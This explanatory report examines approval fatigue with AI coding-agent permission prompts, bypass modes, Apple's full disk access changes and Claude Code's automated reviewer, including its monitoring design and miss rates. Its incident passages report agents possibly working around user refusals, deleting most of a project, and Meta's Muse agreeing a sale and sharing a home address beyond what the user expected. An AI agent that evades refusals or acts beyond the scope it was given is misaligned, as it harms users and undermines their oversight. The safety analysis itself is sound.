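People who use agents at work describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one way of handling a request.

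| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at writes, deletions and changes of privilege | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

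Asked what they would never allow an agent to have, 61.7% of respondents named access to sensitive data and 56.1% named administrator rights, which let a program change anything on the computer. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. These answers describe a sensible approach of paying little attention to harmless requests and more to requests that could do damage.

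In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For each kind of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. This can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk, as the researchers point out, but it is harder to defend for files that contain passwords.

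Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

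Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more from habit, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Experienced users may also review less closely because they rely on watching the agent instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic analysis in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more.

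### Why the surveys and the experiment disagree

Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues recruited, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. If all of them, and no one else, had refused Anthropic's dangerous command, the catch rate would have been about 48%. The testers' rate was 17% at their most attentive. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in care, because practitioners with their own projects have more to lose than paid testers. Recruiting through professional networks and online communities may also have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

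Another difference is that the surveys count people, while the experiment's catch rate counts prompts. A developer who studies five deletion requests a day and clicks through 95 test runs can truthfully say that they read carefully when it matters. However, they still have to glance at every prompt to notice which ones are deletions. Someone who has stopped looking will approve a deletion along with the test runs, while sincerely believing that they check deletions.

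People also tend to describe their habits as better than they are, especially when a question is general. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third admitted to becoming less careful. People can't easily remember prompts they approved without noticing, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

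How carefully a user reads prompts also varies with time pressure and repetition. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that, three hours before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. A third worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". All three could describe their usual habits honestly in a survey and still miss a dangerous prompt when busy.

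### Waiting, watching and clicking

If an agent asks for permission 50 times in a session, and a user busy with other work takes an average of 30 seconds to notice and answer, the agent waits for a total of 25 minutes. The user can shorten this by watching the screen, but then has little time for other work. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that prompts defeat the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who did read the requests, called reading them exhausting.

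In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to report doing this. The correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and it doesn't show which came first. But if interruptions do wear people out, permission prompts meant to protect users' computers could also make those users less careful when they review code.

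In the same survey, developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, so the people whose agents do the most on their own may give prompts the least attention.

It is unclear how much work is lost to permission prompts. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted its automated reviewer, users of the reviewer submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a shared project). Anthropic doesn't explain in the article how it made the comparison. Productive developers, or those whose tasks suit an agent, may be quicker to adopt the reviewer. Pull request counts are also a poor measure of useful work, since a developer can split the same change into several requests.

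These sources also do not measure how prompts affect concentration. They contain ratings of mental effort and complaints about interruptions, but no experiment on how long a programmer takes to resume another task after answering a prompt. That time could easily exceed the few seconds it takes to answer.

### How many prompts people see

No independent field study seems to have counted how many permission prompts users get per session. Zhong and colleagues mention hundreds, and Anthropic mentions dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, but neither gives a distribution. The public collections of agent sessions don't provide these counts either. *SWE-chat* lists users' messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls among the events in its logs, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 sessions, describes its data similarly. Neither description mentions permission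 prompts or how users answered them.

The logs allow a rough estimate of how many prompts a user would see in a session. Baumann and colleagues recorded about 2 million tool calls in almost 18,000 sessions, or about 110 per session. More than 45% of these were commands typed into a shell, a text interface for running programs, which works out to about 50 shell commands per session. A user in manual mode who had set up no exceptions would probably see prompts for most of these, and more for changes to files. Beyond 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Many users would see far fewer prompts because they have told the agent not to ask again about certain commands or have switched the prompts off.

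The number of prompts also depends heavily on the product. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents the same 112 small tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, and had a program answer the prompts. OpenAI's Codex needed 0.4 answers per task on average, Claude Code 0.9, GitHub's Copilot 1.3 and Google's Gemini 2.2. Codex needed so few because it first tried each command in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a program can reach, and prompted only when a command needed to leave it.

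Most users would see more prompts per operation than these averages, because the program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. The averages also come from single-step tasks, so they can't be converted into prompts per session. But they show that agents can do the same work with very different numbers of interruptions. If approval fatigue depends on the number of prompts, as Anthropic's results suggest, users of some products will tire much sooner than users of others.

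### Trust after a mistaken block

There also appears to be no independent field data on how users' trust changes after an AI agent's safeguard blocks a harmless action. Lees and Lee's driving experiment suggests that the effect depends on whether users can see the reason for a false alarm. A programmer might keep trusting a safeguard that blocks a deletion in a folder of temporary files, but not one that blocks a spelling correction without explanation.

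In the closest case from the interviews, a practitioner was fixing a fault with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the user concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that continues after a refusal may simply have found a permitted way to do the task, and in this case the user couldn't tell which had happened.

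The prompt let this user refuse a single action but not the aim behind it. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any action that requires the password. An agent that then gets the password from somewhere else has respected the first objection but not the second. A user who sees this happen may reasonably doubt that answering prompts carefully is worth the effort.

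## Why people switch safeguards off

Users who no longer think permission prompts deserve a careful answer can keep clicking "allow" or stop the prompts. Most agents make stopping them easy. The user can choose "don't ask again" in a prompt, write a rule that always allows a kind of command, or start the agent in bypass mode, where it acts without asking for permission.

Users save time almost immediately by switching off prompts. If a prompt takes five seconds to answer and the setting takes ten seconds to change, the user recovers the ten seconds after two prompts. Users often switch prompts off for one job, such as a large clean-up that would trigger a prompt for every file. But the prompts usually stay off afterwards, because nothing reminds the user to turn them back on.

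The lost protection is also hard to notice. At the assumed rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, about 99.98% of the actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer lets through are harmless, compared with 99.9% of actions when there is no safeguard. The agent carries out about six times as many dangerous actions without the safeguard, but they are still rare enough that a user may work through several sessions without noticing a difference.

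### Smoke alarms near the kitchen

Smoke alarms provide the best evidence that false alarms lead people to disable a safeguard, because researchers can randomly assign different types to households. The two common types are ionisation alarms, which generally react faster to flaming fires, such as burning grease, and photoelectric alarms, which often react faster to smouldering fires, such as those started by cigarettes. Ionisation alarms are also more sensitive to the small particles that cooking produces, so they give more nuisance alarms.

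*Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes such a trial in rural Iowa. A trained installer replaced each household's old alarms with new ones without saying which type they were. The installer returned after 12 and 42 months and sprayed chemical smoke at the alarm nearest the kitchen. The 42-month visit covered 628 homes.

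| | Ionisation | Photoelectric |
|---|---|---|
| Households reporting a nuisance alarm in the year before the 42-month visit | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| Alarms working after 12 months | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Alarms working after 42 months | 80.0% | 86.4% |

The most common fault was a missing battery, which accounted for 40 of the 105 alarms that no longer worked at 42 months. Battery type contributed to failures as well as annoyance. The researchers also assigned battery types at random, and 87.1% of alarms with long-life lithium batteries still worked, compared with 79.2% of those with ordinary ones. That difference is slightly larger than the one between the sensors.

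Devices that had given nuisance alarms had about half the odds of still working. If 85% of the other devices worked, for example, about 74% of these would. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between sensor types, because nobody assigned nuisance alarms at random. Nuisance alarms also explained only part of the difference between the sensors. When Yang and colleagues added them to their statistical model, the effect of sensor type shrank by a little over 15%. They may have undercounted nuisance alarms, since they asked only about the previous 12 months. A household that removed the battery in the second year would have had none to report in the fourth.

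In a study of more than 750 households in Washington state, 20% of ionisation smoke alarms but only 5% of photoelectric ones had stopped working after nine months, according to the University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008). Usually, someone had removed or disconnected the battery.

How easy an alarm is to disable may also matter. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* found that alarms wired into the mains operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery-powered alarms. Removing the battery is not enough to silence a mains alarm. But homes with wired alarms probably differ in other ways, such as age, so the power supply may not explain the whole gap.

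### The car warnings that drivers keep

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, studies drivers' use of warning systems by checking the settings of cars brought to dealers for service. ITS International's *Most Honda owners turn lane departure warning says IIHS* reports the results of its first such study, which covered 184 Hondas. Forward collision warning was on in all but one of the cars, but lane departure warning was on in only a third. Most of these drivers had kept one warning on and switched off another in the same car, so a general dislike of warnings can't explain the result.

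A lane departure system usually tracks the lane markings with a camera and uses the turn signal to tell whether the driver means to cross them. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, so the system warns them about lane changes they meant to make. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study trusted a system with such unnecessary alarms, but they used it for only half an hour, while the Honda owners had months to get tired of theirs.

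A later IIHS study of several makes found some kind of lane system turned on in 51% of vehicles. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* found that the share had risen to 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles eight years later. Use of front crash prevention, which warns of a collision ahead or brakes automatically, hardly changed over the same period, going from 93% to 94%.

The lane systems had improved since the earlier study, when most only gave warnings. Drivers were less likely to leave warning-only systems on than systems that also steer. *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes* tested systems from four carmakers and found that those from Volvo and Chevrolet, which more drivers had left on, steered earlier and more often kept the car from going far over the line. In the latest study, drivers were also more likely to leave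 on systems that alert them by touch, such as vibration, than systems that use sound.

Carmakers had also moved the off switch. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study*, drivers more often left a system on if they had to turn it off through the settings menu instead of with a button. Aimee Cox, who led the research, told F&I and Showroom that the new designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Because both changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

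*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) counted only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, so the rise isn't due to cars that switch their systems back on by themselves. But drivers don't necessarily heed a system that is on, and some may leave it on because they never found the menu for switching it off.

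Drivers seem to have lost some protection by switching the warnings off. Lane departure warning reduced relevant crashes by 11% and crashes with injuries by 21%, according to IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble*. Earlier studies had found larger benefits. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated that the new results would have matched them if every driver had kept the warning on.

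### How code checkers keep programmers' trust

Long before they had agents, programmers had a similar problem with static analysers, which search code for likely mistakes without running it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes selling one at Coverity. In the company's experience, problems arose easily when more than about 30% of reports were false. People began to ignore the tool and overlooked real bugs among the false reports. Programmers who distrusted it then dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports in its established checks, and usually chose to report fewer false bugs rather than find more real ones when it couldn't do both.

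Google set a stricter limit and used a different definition. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a report on which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct reports that the developer doesn't understand and excludes mistaken ones that lead to a useful improvement. Checks shown during code review must keep effective false positives below 10%. Developers can mark a report as not useful, and the team in charge can disable a check that gets too many of these marks.

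These percentages are shares of reports, so a limit of 10% means a precision of at least 90%. At the assumed base rate, a reviewer of agents' actions that missed 17% of dangerous actions could stop at most about one harmless action in 11,000 and still meet Google's limit. That is probably too much to demand, because dangerous actions are far rarer than ordinary bugs, and a programmer who misses a warning about a bug can often still catch it in testing. Google's procedure is easier to copy than its limit. Somebody removes the worst checks for everyone, so individual developers have less reason to stop using the whole tool.

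### How many users have loosened an agent's prompts

According to Anthropic's published figures for June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of all users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The 62% combines very different decisions, from telling the agent to stop asking about one test command to turning off every prompt with bypass mode. The 25% is easier to interpret, but it counts sessions rather than people, so frequent users count for more. Some of these sessions may also have run on disposable machines, where mistakes would do little harm.

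The rules people write for themselves are often very broad. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, and a Python program can delete files, read passwords or start other commands. A programmer who writes such a rule so that the agent can run a test script also lets it do nearly anything else without a prompt.

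It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limits. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half of them did, or roughly 24% of all active users. The numbers were rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic presents these figures, too, as a reason to let its automated reviewer replace most prompts, but they are unflattering to the company because they also show how often its customers switch off a safeguard it built.

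Experienced users are more willing to work without approval prompts and seem to rely more on watching the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from early 2026, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Part of the difference in automatic approval may be due to people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom and stop using it, so that those who stay long enough to become experienced are more trusting.

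Watching the agent can replace prompts only if the user is there and mistakes can be undone. Both may be true in a quick programming session. But if a user starts a long task in bypass mode and goes to lunch, a bad command can run without a prompt or anyone there to stop it.

### Damage after automatic approval

One Cursor user turned off the protection against deletions so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. This case, one of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shows how a sensible exemption can outlast its purpose. The user only needed the agent to delete particular files, but the setting let it delete any file until someone turned the protection back on.

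Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Although 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, the similarity between the two figures doesn't show that bypass mode adds little risk. The reports cover 13 products between February 2024 and March 2026, and some describe security flaws that hadn't yet harmed anyone. People chose to publish them, mostly on a site where programmers report software faults, and nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval went well.

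Leaving the prompts on wouldn't have prevented all 80 cases. If users had answered them as inattentively as Anthropic's paid testers did, most of the dangerous commands would still have run. A user who approves everything unread loses little protection by switching to bypass mode. Someone who skims harmless requests but still stops to check deletions loses more.

Some users also disable the sandbox because it keeps blocking legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. The sandbox is meant to make prompts unnecessary, but when a command fails inside it, many agents prompt the user for permission to run it again outside. After enough of these prompts, some users turn the sandbox off completely, which removes its limits on which files a command can reach.

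Of the reports that showed whether users could undo the harm, 40% described permanent harm, such as a leaked password or the loss of personal files that had no backup. Users usually noticed the harm at once, but in 10% of the reports with this information they noticed only later, and in 8% they never did. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people can't report what they haven't noticed.

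### What "always" turned out to cover

People also remove protection by accident when they misjudge what an exemption covers. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requests permission to run a short script and offers not to ask again about the editing command in it. The requested change is trivial, but accepting the offer would also allow the same command to change other files.

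The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes a more serious misunderstanding in September 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer and sent the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse messaged him, "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the sale.

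*Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that Robb at first said he had never approved what Muse did, but found after going through the records with Meta that he had, at least in part. During setup, Muse had let him choose whether to allow it to message buyers once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had typed in himself. Robb had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer.

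Robb and Meta seem to have understood the permission differently. Permission for "messages" could cover any message, including one that agrees to a sale, or it could cover only handling enquiries, which wouldn't include committing the seller to a price and telling a stranger where he lives. Meta concluded that Muse hadn't broken his privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

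Clearer wording might have helped, but the choice was also too coarse. Robb wanted Muse to answer questions and stop before a deal, but he could only approve every message in advance or none. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) described a system in which every purchase needs approval, while for other tasks users can decide whether Muse must ask and how long a permission lasts. The purchase rule wouldn't have protected Robb, because he was selling, and a time limit wouldn't have helped, because the trouble began within a day.

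After using Muse with too few checks for a while, Robb disconnected it from most of his apps, though he told the Associated Press that he might turn it on again. False alarms can make people give up on a system, and so can a single missing alarm when the user expected one.

### Narrower exemptions and expiry dates

An exemption can be limited to one command, one folder or one session. The Cursor user could have allowed deletions only in the folder with the duplicates. But narrow exemptions are more work, because they leave the user with more prompts to answer and require knowing in advance what the task will need. A programmer who allows only a named test command will get a prompt each time the agent writes a small script to investigate a bug, and may soon replace the narrow rule with one that allows any Python command.

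Software can also ignore exemptions that are too broad. When Claude Code runs with its automated reviewer, it ignores any rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, because commands could then avoid review. Narrower rules still apply. According to Anthropic, the broad rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches modes. This preserves the user's choice, but someone who wrote a rule months earlier may have forgotten it.

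An expiry date keeps a forgotten exemption from staying in force. Many smoke alarms have a button that silences them for a few minutes, long enough to air the kitchen, before they return to normal. A temporary exemption also suits an agent safeguard if the user needs it only for a short job.

Expiry dates work less well for exemptions that people need all the time. A programmer who relies on 20 exemptions that each expire after a week has to make about 1,040 renewals a year. Extending them to 90 days cuts this to about 80, but a forgotten exemption can then stay open for three months. Nearly all renewal requests are also false alarms, since the user wants the same thing as before. Gruber (2024), in *The Mac Is a Power Tool*, called it "infuriating" to keep confirming permissions he had already granted to the same software, although he thought occasional reminders of what he had installed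 were useful.

One way to reduce the renewals is to run the time limit from an exemption's last use, so that exemptions in daily use continue and those made for a single job lapse. But an agent, unlike an app that the user opens, can prevent an exemption from expiring by using it after the user has forgotten about it. The time limit would therefore have to restart only when the agent used the exemption for a kind of action the user had asked for.

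### Locks that the user can't open

An organisation can limit individual users' control over safeguards. According to Anthropic, administrators of Claude Code can set a default mode for everyone, as the health company Garner Health did for its 550 employees, and can add actions that the reviewer must refuse even if a user asks for them. Users can normally avoid these refusals by leaving the mode.

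Evidence from cars suggests that locking a safeguard on is likely to work best when it gives so few false alarms that most people would keep it on anyway. In many current models, drivers can't disable front crash prevention. This probably bothers few of them, because nearly everyone left it on in the earlier studies. Locking the lane warnings on in the Hondas would have forced two thirds of the drivers to keep a feature they had switched off.

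People who can't switch off a safeguard with unhelpful alarms may look for another way around it. Zhong and colleagues observe that restrictive policies block legitimate tasks and can push users to disable protection. A programmer who can't disable it might use another agent that the company doesn't supervise, where nobody would see the damage. Yang and colleagues raise a related concern about linked smoke alarms. If one alarm is missing its battery, the others in the home still sound, but burnt toast can set off all of them and give people a stronger reason to disable the system.

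An administrator who locks a safeguard so that users can't switch it off becomes responsible for removing its false alarms. Google's developers could at least mark a report as not useful and expect somebody to act on it. If users have no such way to report false alarms, the administrator may see only that the safeguard is on everywhere and conclude that it works.

### Apple's extra steps for full disk access

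Apple has tried to make "full disk access" harder to grant without forbidding it. This Mac permission lets an app read all the files on the computer, including emails, messages and browsing history. Apple intended it for software such as backup programs, but makers of AI agents often encourage users to grant it. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, points out that a backup program copies files, while an agent can also interpret them and act on what it finds.

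In September 2026, Jason Aten, a technology writer and columnist for *Inc.*, reported that the AI agent Muse could read his messages although he thought he had refused it permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. If Meta was right, he had given the agent access to his private messages without realising it. In early October, Apple announced that it would require "very explicit user action" for such access, and in November it released a test version of the new design in macOS 27.3.

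*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes how a user grants an app full disk access. The user first finds the app on the disk and adds it to a list. The default button in the next window, "Choose Folders", limits the app to the folders the user selects. To grant full access, the user must instead click "Bypass System Protections", then a separate red "OK" button for each type of data at risk, and then a button to turn on the access. Finally, the user must enter a password and confirm the change.

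Judging by the research on browser warnings, the default button will probably matter more than the extra clicks. The folder option also lets people continue with their task, which a plain refusal doesn't. But Apple hasn't published figures on what people choose, and the design was still in testing in November.

In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) predicts that experienced users like himself will "happily click through" the warnings, while others will be able to use agents without exposing the whole disk. If he is right, the warnings will have the least effect on the people who give agents the most work.

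The new steps also create work for apps that need broad access. An app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones the user has allowed, so its developer has to provide instructions on what to select. Tsai, who develops Mac software, would also like an option to let an app read files without changing them. Without it, a developer whose app only needs to read files has to request write access too, which exposes the user to more risk. Apple plans exceptions for backup and accessibility software, whose users would otherwise get warnings about the access they installed the software for.

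The change doesn't affect permissions that users granted earlier. An agent that already has full disk access keeps it, and users have to review those settings themselves, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Withdrawing every old permission would have broken working software and caused many new requests, most of them for access that people still wanted. But keeping old permissions means that users who granted them under the previous, less informative design don't benefit from the new one.

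Apple has done more to remind users of permissions they have already granted. The menu bar now shows when one app is controlling another, and the settings display a permanent warning sign beside any app with full disk access. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the menu bar reminder, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). One found it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission, such as those that arrange windows on the screen. If the reminder appears all day for harmless tools, users will probably stop noticing it before an agent does anything unexpected. Viticci says a command to turn the reminder off already appears to exist.

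## Automated reviewers that block without asking

With Apple's new steps, the user still decides, but more slowly. Claude Code's auto mode instead gives most decisions to an automated reviewer, which usually decides without asking the user.

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. By late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* described it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law and scripts that run the agent unattended still start in manual mode. People who had chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

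### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask first. If no rule applies, it allows actions that only read or search files, but asks the user the first time the agent reads a file outside the project. It also allows edits inside the project folder, except to some protected files, because programmers normally keep a project under version control, which records every change for later inspection.

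Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run at once. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning through the case before deciding.

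Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can lift a block but never add one, so it can only reduce false blocks and increase misses. These rates imply that it clears about 95% of the harmless actions the filter flags and about 11% of the dangerous ones. That means about five more misses in the 52 real cases. Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000, the second stage prevents roughly 780 false blocks for each extra miss.

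OpenAI made a similar choice for an agent that reviews programmers' code. It accepted that the agent would find slightly fewer problems, because users bypass a slow or noisy tool even if it detects problems well.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

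### What counts as permission

Auto mode has hard and soft blocking rules. A hard rule, such as the built-in one against sending private data to outsiders, blocks an action even if the user asks for it. A soft rule allows the action if the user has asked for exactly what the agent is about to do. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting that branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

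Permission normally covers one action, so the agent needs it again for the next one. This protects users from approving more than they meant to, as Robb did with "Allow Always". But a user who wants the agent to overwrite several branches may run into several blocks that feel like false alarms.

Users can also tell the agent not to do something. If they write "don't push", the reviewer blocks code uploads to the shared server that it would otherwise allow. The reviewer finds this instruction by rereading the conversation at each check. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if the instruction is lost, the reviewer stops enforcing it.

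Since the launch, Anthropic has changed which actions it treats as dangerous. In March, its rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, auto mode allowed this by default in the project the user was working in, but still checked what the code contained. A change like this reduces the number of blocks without improving the reviewer's judgement. Whether the earlier blocks were false positives depends on whether the programmer wanted someone to look at the code first.

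Anthropic has also added rules, such as one against printing a working password into the conversation. The published error rates are for the March version, which ran on an older model, so they may no longer match what users experience.

### What the reviewer can't read

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to justify a bad action. It also doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

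Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on the cases of overreach when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly requested, so showing the reviewer the user's own words is an important protection against false positives.

Leaving out results makes some actions harder for the reviewer to judge. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job by a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made the number up.

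Claude Code now supplies some of the missing facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and reports the result to the reviewer. This can prevent both kinds of error, because the reviewer can let the command run if there is nothing to lose and has a better reason to block it if a day's work would disappear.

### Why a mistaken block costs little

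Suppose the agent tries to delete a temporary folder with a command that uses a variable in place of the folder's path. If the reviewer can't determine which path the variable stands for, it blocks the command, since the path could be any folder's. The agent can then try again with the full path. If the deletion is harmless, the second command passes, and the false positive has delayed the agent by a few seconds without interrupting the user.

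Anthropic designed auto mode around this kind of recovery. Each block includes an instruction for the agent to find a safer way and not to evade the restriction. According to Anthropic, the agent typically needs one retry after a false positive.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the next request. If the false-positive rate were a steady 0.4%, false blocks alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Most sessions would end long before that, but an agent that works for days might not. If nobody was present to answer, the March version ended the whole task. Anthropic has since changed this, and the agent now skips only the blocked action and continues with the rest.

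Retrying doesn't help if the reviewer lacks a fact that the agent can't supply. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it, so it may block every upload to another server that the user's company owns. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually have this kind of cause, and that listing the company's code servers and main internal services clears up the most common false positives. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft this list from the project's files and recent commands. One correction can remove a large share of the false alarms, as with the drug pair that set off half of one hospital's most serious interaction alerts.

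Claude Code also blocks an action when the connection fails or the reviewer's answer arrives in a form it can't read, because the action hasn't been checked. This is a sensible precaution, but for the user it is one more harmless action that didn't run. A 0.4% error rate for the reviewer's decisions probably leaves out these blocks, since they don't involve a judgement.

### What the user no longer sees

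When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code shows a notification and adds the action to a list of recent blocks, where the user can still approve it. The reason it gives is usually just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the user may have to work out why the action was blocked. Someone who left the agent running overnight may look only at the finished work and miss the block.

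The finished work may not show what the block changed. If the reviewer wrongly refuses to let an agent install a package, for example, the agent might write its own, less reliable version of the same function. The user would then review unfamiliar code without knowing that the safeguard's false alarm was the reason for it.

Misses are even harder to see, since an action that the reviewer wrongly allows looks like any other. People normally learn from experience how often an alarm is right, but users of auto mode see few blocks and seldom have a reason to investigate the actions that went through. They therefore have to rely mostly on published figures when deciding how much to trust the reviewer.

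### The evidence for making it the default

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that auto mode protects people better than prompts they approve without reading. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports this for obviously dangerous commands. The company also looked for harm in real use, which is closer to what users care about.

Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious at 7 out of 10 or above, and level 7 includes deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every level of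 severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more harm per session overall. This could happen if a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. The systems may instead have flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, in which case auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks.

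Users also chose their own mode during those months. Auto mode was still a preview, and people who tried it may have had different tasks or habits, or more experience. Auto mode sessions may also have been longer, which would have given the agent more chances to do harm and made the comparison unfair to auto mode. A randomised trial would settle most of this, and Anthropic could have run one while introducing the new default by switching some users a few weeks before others.

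The evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests is unexplained. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users wanted fewer interruptions, but removing most prompts would produce this result even if the reviewer worked poorly.

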